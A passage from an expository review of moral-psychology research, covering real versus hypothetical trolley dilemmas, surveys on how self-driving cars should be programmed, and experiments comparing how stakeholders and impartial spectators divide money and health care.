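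Tassy and colleagues take the different effects of closeness as evidence that judgment and choice rely on at least partly different psychological processes. A simpler possible explanation is that a single process produces both answers, but gives more weight to the respondent's own interests when predicting their behaviour. Losing a parent would be terrible for the respondent, and that loss matters more to what they would do than to what is acceptable for people in general.

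That doesn't explain why students were more willing to sacrifice a stranger than to call it acceptable. Tassy and colleagues suggest that saving many people feels rewarding, while cultural norms have more influence on judgments. The word "acceptable" may also have led some students to apply a strict standard. But Barak-Corren and colleagues found a similar gap without using that word or asking the same person twice. They asked separate samples about one dilemma at a time, and people were more likely to say they would flip the switch than that they should, mainly when it diverted the boxcar.

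### Five mice or one

People may be wrong about what they would do. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared predictions with behaviour in the mouse experiment described earlier.

Students first rated, in an online questionnaire, how appropriate it was to sacrifice someone in ten imagined dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came to the laboratory one at a time and decided whether to press the button that would redirect the shock from five mice to one. The experimenter stayed in the room. No mouse received a shock, whatever the student did. Another 83 students answered the written version.

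In the imagined version, 66 per cent said they would press the button, and in the laboratory 84 per cent did. Bostyn and colleagues had expected the opposite, based on an influential theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene that people refuse to sacrifice because of an emotional reaction. On this theory, seeing live mice should arouse more emotion than reading about them and so produce more refusals.

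The comparison has weaknesses. Bostyn and colleagues gave the imagined version to the students left over after filling the real condition, rather than assigning people at random. Students in the laboratory were also, on average, 55 per cent certain that no shock would come, although only 12 were completely certain. Most still felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the most sceptical students didn't change the results. But even moderate doubts may have made it easier to press the button.

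Students who approved more of sacrifice in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would redirect the shock from the imagined mice (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relationship). Their approval did not significantly predict whether they redirected it from the real mice (odds ratio 1.35). None of the personality measures predicted the real choice either, including a measure of psychopathic traits that was related to approval of sacrifice in the questionnaire.

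Students' answers to the imagined dilemmas did predict how they experienced the real one. Those who had approved more of sacrifice reported less doubt and discomfort, and if they pressed the button, they pressed it sooner.

### Whether imagined answers failed to predict behaviour

*Psychological Science* published four commentaries on the mouse experiment in 2019, along with Bostyn and Roets's reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* Evans and Brandt made the most important statistical criticism, which was that a significant result for imagined mice and a non-significant one for real mice don't show that the two results differ. When they tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant.

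For the real choice, the published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7. The questionnaire may therefore be unrelated to behaviour, or as strongly related to it as to the imagined choice. Bostyn and Roets estimate that their real-life sample had at least a 97 per cent chance of detecting a relationship that strong, which is hard to reconcile with such a wide interval.

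They accept that their study couldn't settle whether the two relationships differ. In their own reanalysis, a weaker relationship with real behaviour was only about 1.5 times as credible as no difference. Timing also complicates the comparison, because the 83 students judged the imagined mice straight after the ten dilemmas, while the others waited a week or two before seeing the real ones. Answers given in one sitting can influence each other, which is why Miller and colleagues collected some of their answers years apart.

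Plunkett and Greene argued that Bostyn and colleagues had misunderstood what trolley dilemmas are for. Researchers mainly use them to find out why the same people respond differently to the switch and the footbridge, rather than to predict which people will act. Plunkett and Greene also combined students' ratings of sacrificing and of refusing into a single score, which came close to predicting the real choice. Bostyn and Roets replied that the combined score rested on untested assumptions and that differences between people are worth studying too.

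Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended imagined dilemmas on other grounds. Few people ever face a choice like the trolley driver's, but everyone judges others who make hard decisions. A question about an imagined act can therefore measure something important even if it predicts no one's behaviour. This is a good defence of using such answers to study moral judgment, and Bostyn and Roets agree with it, but it does not support using them as forecasts.

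Researchers who had already run trolley-style experiments with real consequences objected that the deception could make participants suspicious. Bostyn and Roets answered that they had measured suspicion and found it didn't alter their results. They also pointed out that a student deciding whether to press the button couldn't know whether the shocks would follow, so delivering them wouldn't have made the set-up more believable.

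### Shocks to people and losses of money

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) replaced the mice with people and the pretend shocks with real ones. In two studies with a total of 794 participants, each participant could let two people receive a painful but safe shock or have a third person receive it instead. All three people were working with the experimenters. Bostyn describes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* how participants walked up to the third person, looked them in the eyes and pressed a button on their shoulder.

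Two weeks earlier, participants had answered a set of imagined dilemmas, including whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout knowing that the bomb would also hit a kindergarten. These answers "moderately" predicted real choices, according to the paper's abstract, although Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his own account. Either description implies that imagined answers contain some information about behaviour. This study is better evidence on that question than the mouse experiment because it had several times as many participants. Physical distance from the person who might receive the shock made no significant difference to people's choices.

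After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third changed their decision, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that a person's first choice did not predict their second. Two-thirds could still have chosen the same way twice if one option was popular in both rounds. For example, if 79 per cent redirected the shock each time, regardless of what they had done before, about a third would switch.

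The switching shows that a death toll can leave out most of a situation. The choice was still between one shock and two, but now some of the people had already been hurt. Some participants also thought that two people could comfort each other, while the third would suffer alone. Others didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate. Someone comparing "one shock" with "two shocks" from outside would not know about the seating or who had already been hurt.

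*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) used money instead of pain. In its online game, each bag on a trolley track stood for another participant's one-dollar bonus, and pulling a lever moved the trolley to a side track. The person deciding would keep their own bonus whatever they chose. Six of the 15 scenarios had at least one bag on each track but more on one than the other. In those six, about 87 per cent of the 301 participants always chose to destroy fewer bonuses.

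Participants had answered imagined life-and-death trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. Those who had consistently chosen the smaller loss were more likely to do so again with real money (p = 0.003 on a one-sided test that Dickinson had planned in advance). This is notable after so long, though making someone lose a dollar is much easier than giving them an electric shock. Past answers did not clearly predict who would pull the lever when doing so destroyed more bonuses or the same number.

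Dickinson describes the results of the research with mice as mixed. The studies of people and money make it unlikely that imagined answers are useless for prediction in general. But neither study compared real choices with imagined versions of the same choices, so they can't show whether making a dilemma real changes how many people sacrifice the one.

### Why the studies point in different directions

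A 2014 experiment by Natalie Gold, Andrew Colman and Briony Pulford did make that comparison, and its result was the reverse of the one with mice. The researchers had set aside meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage, and participants could click a switch so that one child would lose a meal instead of five. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* explains that some participants saw photographs and short biographies of some of the children and knew that their decisions would affect the donation. Others imagined making the same choice.

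The table shows the share of people willing to harm the one in each study. The more embedded question is always on the right.

| Comparison | Less embedded | More embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger: acceptable, then "would you?" | 50% | 58% |
| Immediate family: acceptable, then "would you?" | 38% | 30% |
| Mice: imagined, then real | 66% | 84% |
| Meals, British participants: imagined, then real | 91% | 80% |
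| Meals, Chinese participants: imagined, then real | 73% | 49% |

Embedding therefore has no single effect on willingness to sacrifice one for many. People were less willing when dilemmas were rewritten to seem near rather than distant, as described earlier, but more willing in the experiment with mice. In the experiment on meals, making the choice real lowered willingness in both cultures, by 24 percentage points among Chinese participants and 11 among British ones.

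Some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing a real choice with an imagined one about something else. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas* points out that in one of the studies by Gold's team, fewer people said they would act in an ordinary trolley story than acted in the real choice about meals. The trolley story involved railway workers dying, while the real choice involved orphans missing a meal, so the difference may not mean that people are more willing to sacrifice when a choice is real.

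Bostyn and Roets suggest that the type of harm matters. Their students faced animals that seemed about to be hurt, whereas the meals were an extra benefit for children on another continent, weeks later. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who imagined each choice imagined the same harm as those who faced it. The type of harm would also have to affect how well people predict their own choices. Perhaps students reading about mice underestimated how hard it would be to do nothing while five of them got hurt, and clicking away a real child's meal felt worse than people had expected. Gold and colleagues raise the more general possibility that strange scenarios make people think in unusual ways. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people imagining a choice may care more about appearing virtuous. None of these experiments tested which explanation is right.

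People may also treat the switch and footbridge dilemmas more alike when the choices are real. In 2015, Gold, Pulford and Colman added a version in which participants could save five meals by dragging a photograph of one child into the path of the threat. Fewer people judged this permissible than judged clicking the switch permissible, but the shares who did each did not differ significantly. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, and dragging a photograph is very different from pushing a man.

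A personal stake has a more predictable effect, because it draws people toward whichever option protects their own interests, whether that option causes less harm or more. Tassy and colleagues' students were less willing to sacrifice a parent than to call the sacrifice acceptable. In *What we say and what we do*, participants were more willing to let someone else be hurt for money when the money was real.

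## Self-driving cars and the gap between approving a rule and buying the car

Engineers can decide in advance what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. People can therefore judge the rule, decide whether to buy a car that follows it, and say whether the law should require it. Their answers to these three questions differ considerably.

### Approving, buying and requiring by law

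*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the main story, a car is about to hit a group of pedestrians and can save them only by swerving and killing its passenger. Respondents considered cars programmed either to minimise deaths or to protect the passenger at all costs. Ratings in the table run up to 100, and ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average.

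| Study | People | Is the sacrifice moral? | Would you buy it or require it by law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to kill one passenger than ten pedestrians | |
| 2 | 451 | 23% approved of saving one pedestrian this way, and more approved as the number rose | |
| 3 | 259 | Rated 54–66 with a relative also in the car | Median likelihood of buying: 19 if the car minimises deaths, 50 if it protects passengers |
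| 4 | 267 | Median of 50 points out of 100 | 50 points for other people's cars, 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | Median rating of 70 | Support for a legal requirement: 33–46 at its highest |
| 6 | 393 | | Support for regulation: 36–48 at its highest. Median likelihood of buying: 21 with regulation, 59 without |

The fourth study most directly compares what people want in other people's cars with what they would buy themselves. Respondents divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, first by how moral each was, then by how comfortable they were with other cars using it, and then by how likely they were to buy a car that used it. Programming the car to kill its passenger to save ten people scored as well on comfort with other cars using it as on morality, but lower on likelihood of purchase.

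Putting people inside the situation can't by itself explain the gap. In the third study, respondents imagined themselves in the car both when they judged the morality of the sacrifice and when they predicted whether they would buy the car.

### Why this is a social dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues call the result a social dilemma, meaning that everyone does better if all cooperate, but each person does better by not cooperating. As an invented example, suppose a million people each own a self-driving car and also walk. In each of ten crashes a year, a car can save either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. The table gives one owner's chance of dying in such a crash, in deaths per million people a year.

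| | Everyone else's car minimises deaths | Everyone else's car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Own car minimises deaths | 10 | 110 |
| Own car protects its passenger | 0 | 100 |

A protective car lowers its owner's risk by 10 in a million, whatever other people buy. But if everyone buys one, everyone's risk is 100 in a million instead of 10.

Someone answering an outside-view question about which world is better compares the top-left cell of the table with the bottom-right cell. A buyer can't choose between those worlds, because their purchase only moves them up or down a column. Someone can therefore prefer the world where all cars minimise deaths and still buy a protective car without contradicting themselves.

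The dilemma doesn't explain why people opposed a law, since a law that bound everyone would move them from the bottom right to the top left, where each of them is safer. They may have opposed it because a law about self-driving cars leaves people free to drive themselves. They may also have objected to the state requiring anyone to sacrifice their life. The fifth study gives some support to this second reason, because people were even less willing to require the sacrifice of human drivers than of passengers in self-driving cars.

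Bonnefon and colleagues worry that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents. If it puts people off buying self-driving cars, ordinary accidents that the cars would have avoided will continue. They also warn that public opinion may change, because they ran their surveys when the issue was very new.

### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) changed the respondent's position but kept the question the same. At Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, they randomly assigned people to the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer. Everyone saw overhead sketches of the road and had 15 seconds to answer "How should the autonomous vehicle act in your opinion?" The car acts in every version, so the assigned role changes the respondent's imagined stake without giving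 them anything to do.

In the first two experiments, 325 and 365 people weighed the life of one passenger against the lives of one, two, five or ten pedestrians. People assigned to be the passenger were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, those assigned to be a pedestrian were the most willing, and observers were in between. But most "passengers" would still sacrifice themselves to save several pedestrians. In two more experiments, 312 and 388 people weighed one pedestrian against up to ten passengers, and most "pedestrians" would sacrifice themselves to save several passengers.

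People's own stake affected their ranking more when equal numbers of pedestrians and passengers were at risk. In the fourth experiment, most pedestrians and observers thought the car should save one pedestrian rather than one passenger, but passengers didn't share this preference.

Mayer and colleagues suggest that concern for the greater number can partly reconcile the positions. Their results support this better for students than for the public. In both student samples, the difference between passengers and pedestrians shrank as more lives were at stake. In both online panel samples, whose members averaged nearly 50 years old, the difference stayed about the same on the paper's measure.

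People might have offered to sacrifice themselves just to look good. To test this, the researchers asked 1,380 people to imagine being a pedestrian whose death would save five passengers. Some said directly whether the car should kill the five to save the pedestrian. Others read a statement that it should, alongside a statement about their month of birth, and said only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two. The researchers couldn't tell what any individual thought, but could estimate the overall share from birth statistics. The share who would sacrifice the five was 41.0 per cent with direct questioning and 40.1 per cent with indirect questioning.

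Some of that 41 per cent may have been acting on principle. A German government ethics commission holds that people who create a traffic risk, such as passengers, must not sacrifice uninvolved people to save themselves. No participants in this experiment judged as observers, so it can't show whether people were following that principle or protecting themselves.

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, measured how people's assigned position affected their choice between saving one passenger and saving one pedestrian. In their first study, 32.4 per cent of people assigned to be the passenger would sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 30.7 per cent of observers and 22.8 per cent of people assigned to be the pedestrian. Time pressure made a larger difference than position, as 21.5 per cent of people told to answer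 within five seconds would sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 per cent of those given 30 seconds.

Imagining a personal stake therefore shifts people's moral judgments, but people in every position usually still want to save the larger group. Much of the gap that Bonnefon and colleagues found probably comes from asking people whether they would buy the car.

### Whether buyers forget that they also walk

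Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, argue instead that people reject the car that minimises deaths because the story shows them only the passenger's position and they overlook that car owners are pedestrians too.

They tested this in three experiments with 300 people each. Some participants read that they were the sole passenger in a car heading for ten pedestrians. Others read that they could be the passenger or "one of the 10 pedestrians". In the first two experiments, participants divided an imaginary £50,000 between a car that would swerve, killing the passenger, and one that would stay on course, killing the pedestrians. The table shows how much more participants would spend on the car that swerves.

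| Person in the story | Could only be the passenger | Could be the passenger or a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, first experiment | −£10,040 | £30,027 |
| Stranger, first experiment | £10,640 | £32,813 |
| Participant, second experiment | −£5,973 | £28,360 |
| Stranger, second experiment | £11,307 | £30,813 |

Mentioning both positions reversed people's spending on cars for themselves and strengthened their moral approval of swerving. In the third experiment, it made them more willing to buy and ride in the car that swerves than the one that stays on course. Their purchasing intentions therefore agreed with their moral judgments once they considered both positions.

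But the story with both positions also removes the social dilemma. In it, people decide whether to buy a car that might be heading towards them, whereas a real owner is nearly always inside the car when its programming matters. As pedestrians, owners depend on the cars other people buy, so reminding them that they also walk doesn't change the advantage of owning a protective car.

Self-interest could also explain some of the new answers. Martin and colleagues' story doesn't state the reader's odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian. The researchers say the odds are even, so that neither option is safer for the reader. But a reader who thinks they are equally likely to be any of the 11 people would put their chance of dying at 1 in 11 if the car swerves and 10 in 11 if it doesn't. Veil-of-ignorance experiments, in which people choose without knowing who they will be, use such odds deliberately.

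Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for the stories about strangers, where spending on the car that swerves also rose by about £20,000. Mentioning the pedestrians' position probably makes people pay more attention to the pedestrians. Martin and colleagues' argument may apply better to laws than to purchases, because a law protects people both when they ride and when they walk. The researchers didn't ask about laws, and their participants spent no real money.

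### A representative sample in Sweden

Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024), in *Should it stay, or swerve?*, asked a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes how to program self-driving cars, and collected 12,815 decisions. In their story, a rock falls in front of a car. The car can hit the rock, killing everyone inside, or swerve into the other lane, killing everyone on a pedestrian crossing. Each group had between one and five people.

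Respondents chose to spare the pedestrians in 78 per cent of decisions. The figure fell to 61 per cent when the pedestrians were crossing illegally and rose to 89 per cent when they were children.

In most decisions, respondents saved the greater number, but only 20 per cent did so every time it was possible. This is a strict test, since one careless answer was enough to fail it. But the estimated preferences also differ from a simple count of lives. With one pedestrian on the crossing, the average respondent wanted the car to swerve only if it carried about four passengers or more. On average, respondents gave about equal weight to each additional passenger and each pedestrian after the first.

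This reluctance to kill the first pedestrian may have little to do with whether the people at risk are pedestrians or passengers. The pedestrians were out of the car's path, so killing them meant redirecting the danger towards people it didn't threaten, as in the trolley problem. In the Düsseldorf sketches, however, the pedestrians were in the car's path.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the largest survey of this kind, a website that collected 39.6 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw two possible outcomes of a crash and clicked on one to answer "What should the self-driving car do?" Each outcome killed one group of up to five characters and spared another. The scenarios varied nine features, including the characters' number, age, sex and social status, and whether they were passengers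 or pedestrians.

Awad and colleagues measured how much each feature changed a group's chance of being spared, averaging over the other features. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. People spared the young rather than the old about 75 per cent of the time, a 49-point advantage. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak.

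Countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America. People from more individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the greater number.

The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. The dilemmas also presented every outcome as certain, whereas a real car would have to estimate who might die. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) also report criticism that the website's two-option dilemmas are too simple and that the site resembles a game.

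### Turning choices into a voting rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used Moral Machine data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* to build a system that could make ethical choices for a self-driving car. They had 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or about 14 per person.

The system first learns how much weight each voter gives to features such as the number and age of the victims. It can then score any outcome for that voter, including ones they never saw. People don't always answer consistently, so the model treats each answer as the score plus random error. If outcomes *a* and *b* have average scores μ<sub>a</sub> and μ<sub>b</sub>, the probability that someone prefers *a* is

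$$P(a \succ b)=\Phi(\mu_a-\mu_b)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 0.5 gives 69 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 98 per cent.

Next, the system combines the voters' models into a single model of society's preferences. In an unavoidable crash, it uses this model to hold a simulated vote on the available outcomes. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for cases where there is no technical solution and the law doesn't settle what the car should do.

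Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this problem disappears in their model. If *a* has a higher average score than *b*, any ranking that places *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. The outcome with the highest average score therefore wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for moving up someone's ranking. The car can simply choose that outcome.

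The voting rules agree, though, because the combined model replaces any opposing camps in the public with one set of average scores and random variation around them. If people in a divided society voted directly, different rules could still produce different winners.

### What the voters were not asked

Noothigattu and colleagues describe the winning outcome as the one society views as "least catastrophic". That is a judgment about how bad the outcomes are, but visitors to the website chose what the car should do, which can also be a question about right and wrong. Someone who clicked to save a pedestrian may have thought that the passenger's death was less bad, or that it would be wrong for the car to kill the pedestrian.

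Respondents on the website also saw every crash from above and were never asked to answer as a passenger, a driver or a legislator. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the respondent's relationship to the characters, but say their earlier American research didn't find a strong effect of doing so.

The Düsseldorf experiments suggest that passengers' votes would usually produce the same result when the choice is between one life and several. When the numbers are equal, asking passengers could change the result, especially since the website's preference for pedestrians was weak.

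Votes about what a self-driving car should do may not apply to human drivers. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) had people judge identical crashes. Participants considered an action more justifiable when a human driver took it than when a self-driving car did. The difference shrank, but didn't disappear, when the car had a name and was described as having a mind.

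The failure to ask people to judge as legislators is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to base policy on the votes. Awad and colleagues argue that people's willingness to buy self-driving cars and tolerate them on the roads will depend on whether they find the rules acceptable. But votes on single crashes can't show whether people would buy a car that follows a rule they approve of, or want the law to require that rule. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people approved of a rule but didn't want to buy cars that followed it or have the law require it.

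*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) questions whether a benchmark made of dilemmas like these can show that a system's choice is moral. Researchers still use the data as a target. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how closely their preferences in 10,000 generated crash scenarios match those of the website's visitors. A model with a perfect score would share the visitors' average preferences, but the score would not show whether passengers or voters would accept its decisions.

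### Virtual reality and driverless taxis

Virtual reality can make the respondent's position more vivid than a sketch can. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 works, including several on driving. In one study of 189 people, willingness to sacrifice oneself reached 70 per cent when it would save five to seven pedestrians. In another, 15 people experienced crashes both as a driver and as a passenger in a self-driving car, and none sacrificed themselves. They felt more responsible when driving. The second study is too small to be conclusive, but the contrast is a reason not to treat 70 per cent as a general figure.

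How vividly a driving dilemma is presented may matter less than whether people face it as passengers or pedestrians. In one of the reviewed studies, presenting dilemmas in virtual reality instead of on a screen made little difference. Mayer and colleagues describe another virtual-reality experiment in which passengers were less willing than pedestrians to have the car drive off a cliff, as Mayer and colleagues' own results from sketches would suggest. Neither experiment gave people a real stake in the outcome, because a virtual crash can't hurt anyone.

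In recent work, Cecchini and colleagues used written stories, videos and immersive simulations to test how people judge ordinary traffic incidents. The driver's character affected judgments more strongly and consistently than whether the driver obeyed the rules or caused a collision. Participants always judged someone else's driving, so the study can't show how a personal stake would affect their judgments. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) repeats the first survey by Bonnefon and colleagues with language models instead of people, so it can't show whether public opinion has changed since 2015.

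Self-driving taxis now operate in some American cities, and their passengers bear the risk of the car's programming without buying the car. Researchers could therefore run a more realistic test. They could ask residents which rule the city should require, then tell them which rule a taxi follows and see whether they still take the ride.

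## How observers and people with a stake divide money and health care

Respondents in the self-driving car surveys had nothing to gain or lose from their answers. In experiments where people divide real money, researchers can give two people the same decision but let one keep part of the money and pay the other a flat fee.

### Dividing 20 dollars

*Social Preferences and Moral Biases* (Croson and Konow, 2009) compared how stakeholders and spectators divide money in an experiment with 300 undergraduates. In the first round, two strangers, X and Y, shared 10 dollars. X chose the split in some sessions, and chance determined it in others. In a surprise second round, either Y or a third person, Z, depending on the session, split another 20 dollars between X and Y. Y was a stakeholder who kept whatever X didn't get, while Z was a spectator who earned 20 dollars regardless of the split.

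The person deciding didn't know how the first round had gone, so they chose how much to give X under each of the six possible splits. Someone who wanted X and Y to finish equal would aim for 15 dollars each. For example, if X had received 6 dollars in the first round and Y 4, X would need 9 of the 20 dollars. Averaged over the six splits, X would need 10 dollars.

| First split made by | Second split made by | Average given to X, in dollars | Extra given to X for each dollar Y received in the first round |
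|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Stakeholder | 8.23 | 0.70 |
| Chance | Spectator | 10.13 | 0.98 |
| X | Stakeholder | 6.49 | 0.93 |
| X | Spectator | 9.66 | 1.28 |
| *Equal totals* | | 10.00 | 1.00 |

When the first split was random, spectators almost exactly equalised the totals. Their averages were also close to one another, with a standard deviation of $0.41, compared with $2.45 for stakeholders. Stakeholders gave X $1.90 less than spectators did.

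The gap widened to $3.17 when X had chosen the first split. Both stakeholders and spectators punished a stingy X more than they rewarded a generous one, but stakeholders punished more and rewarded less. Of the 30 stakeholders in these sessions, 13 gave X less than the least generous spectator did and only one gave X nothing, so the gap was not produced by a few very selfish people.

Croson and Konow call the gap a "moral bias" because they treat the spectators' choices as the measure of what people think is right. They deliberately leave open how the bias works. Having a stake may lead people to convince themselves that a larger share is fair, or it may change only their behavior, so that they take the larger share knowing it's unfair. Asking stakeholders what a neutral person would consider fair could help distinguish these explanations.

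The sessions with a random first split isolate the effect of a stake unusually well, because stakeholders and spectators made the same decision about the same real money in the same format. When X had chosen the split, Y had also experienced X's generosity or meanness, so Y differed from the spectators in more than having a stake. Even the spectators didn't take a pure outside view, because they chose what would happen rather than judging which outcome was better.

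Their agreement on equality also depends on the situation. Croson and Konow deliberately left out any detail suggesting that someone had earned the money or needed it more. They note that in other experiments, where participants earned the money, people have cared about who deserved it. Suppose one worker packs 30 boxes, another packs 10, and they have 20 dollars to share. Equality gives each worker 10 dollars, while equity, or reward in proportion to contribution, gives them 15 and 5. Two spectators with nothing to gain could easily disagree about which is fairer.

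### Three ways of being impartial

A spectator is impartial because they have nothing to gain. The philosopher John Rawls proposed another way to make people impartial, the veil of ignorance, in which they choose rules for a society without knowing what place they will have in it. They have a stake in the rules but can't choose ones that favour themselves.

Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, tested whether these routes lead to the same division. Their 192 participants, students at a German university, worked in groups of four. Three members of each group received a low, a medium and a high endowment. All four then proposed how to divide another 180 units of money, worth 18 euros, among those three, and the experimenters carried out one proposal at random. The participants decided from one of three positions:

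- Veiled stakeholders were the three people who would share the money. They knew the sizes of the endowments but not which was theirs.
- Involved spectators received a flat fee and none of the 180 units. They did get a low, medium or high endowment of their own, and knew which.
- Detached observers received the same flat fee and a fixed endowment that didn't correspond to anyone's position.

The endowments changed over 12 rounds. In the most unequal round, the three people started with 0, 20 and 100 units, so giving them another 100, 80 and 0 would leave each with 100. Aguiar and colleagues argue that because the endowments were arbitrary, an impartial person has no reason to leave one person with more than another. Detached observers equalised the final amounts in 68 per cent of their decisions, compared with 57 per cent for veiled stakeholders and 54 per cent for involved spectators.

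The veil may have produced less equality because it turns a division into a lottery. Suppose a veiled stakeholder in the most unequal round gives all 180 units to the person with the highest endowment. The final amounts are 0, 20 and 280, and the stakeholder has an equal chance of receiving each. The average is 100, which an equal division would give them for certain. Every division has this average because three people always share 300 units. A selfish person behind the veil therefore has no reason to choose equality unless they dislike risk, and one who enjoys risk has a reason to choose an unequal division.

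The results partly support this explanation. Veiled stakeholders who described themselves as more willing to take risks chose less equal divisions, and the researchers found no significant relationship in the other two groups. But the estimated relationship was nearly as strong for involved spectators (0.14) and detached observers (0.11) as for veiled stakeholders (0.17). The main difference is that there were 156 veiled stakeholders and only 42 people in each of the other groups, which made the smaller groups' estimates much less precise. As with the mouse experiment, these results don't show that the relationship differs between groups. People who like risk may mind inequality less whether or not their own money is involved.

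Risk can't explain why involved spectators differed from detached observers, since neither group could receive any of the 180 units. Involved spectators tended to favour people in their own position. When they departed from equality, low-endowment spectators gave the low-endowment person about 20 units more than detached observers did. Spectators with medium and high endowments also favoured their counterparts, though the evidence is weaker. Sharing an arbitrary position was apparently enough to make people partial. The same could happen in a survey about income distributions, because a respondent asked to judge as an outsider still knows whether they are rich or poor.

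Having a stake sometimes makes people more egalitarian. Aguiar and colleagues describe a questionnaire study by Amiel and colleagues in which people who imagined living with the results of an economic policy were less willing than detached observers to accept transfers from the poor to the rich. In a study by Traub and colleagues, people choosing an income distribution for themselves were more averse to inequality than people choosing as umpires. The size of the stake may matter, because a bad draw in the German experiment cost a few euros, while someone who imagines being poor for life has a much stronger reason to want equality.

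### Reasoning behind a veil before deciding

Researchers can also use the veil as an exercise before asking an ordinary moral question. Suppose killing one person would save five. Someone equally likely to be any of the six has a five in six chance of dying if nobody acts and a one in six chance if somebody does, so even a selfish person in that position would want somebody to act.

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) had people reason from behind a veil of ignorance and then make a decision without it. These people chose the greater good more often than people who hadn't done the exercise, in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a policy decision about self-driving cars. They were also more likely to give real money to the more effective of two charities, so the effect extends beyond hypothetical choices.

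Huang and colleagues report that anchoring, probabilistic reasoning and general perspective-taking can't explain these results. Perspective-taking is relevant to the car experiments by Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in which people's preferences changed when a story mentioned both the passenger's and the pedestrians' positions. If Huang and colleagues are right, thinking about other people's positions has less effect than thinking about them impartially.

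The veil of ignorance may not improve people's judgment. A person behind it imagines being one of the possible victims but never the person who has to kill. Someone who thinks they have a reason not to kill, even to save more lives, could accept that the killing would improve their own odds of survival behind the veil and still refuse to do it. The exercise may therefore lead people to favour the greater good partly by drawing their attention away from the act of killing, which is what many of them object to.

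The veil of ignorance also doesn't always lead people to maximise the total. Rawls argued that people behind it would choose a principle that favours the worst-off. According to Aguiar and colleagues, participants in laboratory experiments usually choose a mixture of principles that weighs merit, equality, efficiency and need. A dilemma with two options and equal odds of being anyone affected leaves little room for such a mixture, because saving the larger group always gives the participant a better chance of survival.

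During the COVID-19 pandemic, when American hospitals faced possible ventilator shortages, the same team tested the exercise on whether younger patients should get priority, a question in which people's interests differed by age. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked people which policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. In preregistered studies of 414 and 1,276 people, the exercise made participants more willing to save younger patients. The change was greatest among older participants, who went from opposing priority for the young to supporting it.

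Suppose a ventilator would give a young patient 50 more years of life and an older one 15. Someone with an even chance of being either patient can expect 25 more years if the young patient gets it and 7.5 if the older one does. The researchers conclude that the exercise eliminates self-serving bias. Older people's original view does look self-serving, but some of them may also have thought that every patient has an equal claim to treatment. That belief has no bearing on which choice gives a person the best odds. The second study repeated the first result, but the same researchers ran both.

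### Six ways to ask what a treatment is worth

Health economists have to decide whether survey respondents should think of themselves, other people or both, and whether to ask them before anyone knows who will need treatment ("ex ante") or afterwards ("ex post"). Dolan and colleagues combined these choices into six perspectives, which the blog Healthcare Economist reproduces in a chart. The table below puts them in simpler words.

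| Whose treatment the respondent values | Before the need is known | Once the need is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Their own ("personal") | Only you might fall ill. | Only you are ill. |
| Other people's ("social") | Others might fall ill, but you won't. | Others are ill, but you aren't. |
| Both ("socially inclusive personal") | You and others might all fall ill. | You and others are all ill. |

Olofsson, Hjalte and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of perspective when eliciting preferences for health*, applied all six perspectives to a treatment for hepatitis C. They surveyed 513 Swedes, asking half before the need for treatment was known and half after. Each person said what they would pay for themselves, for others and for both. The figures below come from the people who considered a treatment that would raise the cure rate from 65 to 95 per cent. At the time, 10 kronor were worth about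 1 euro.

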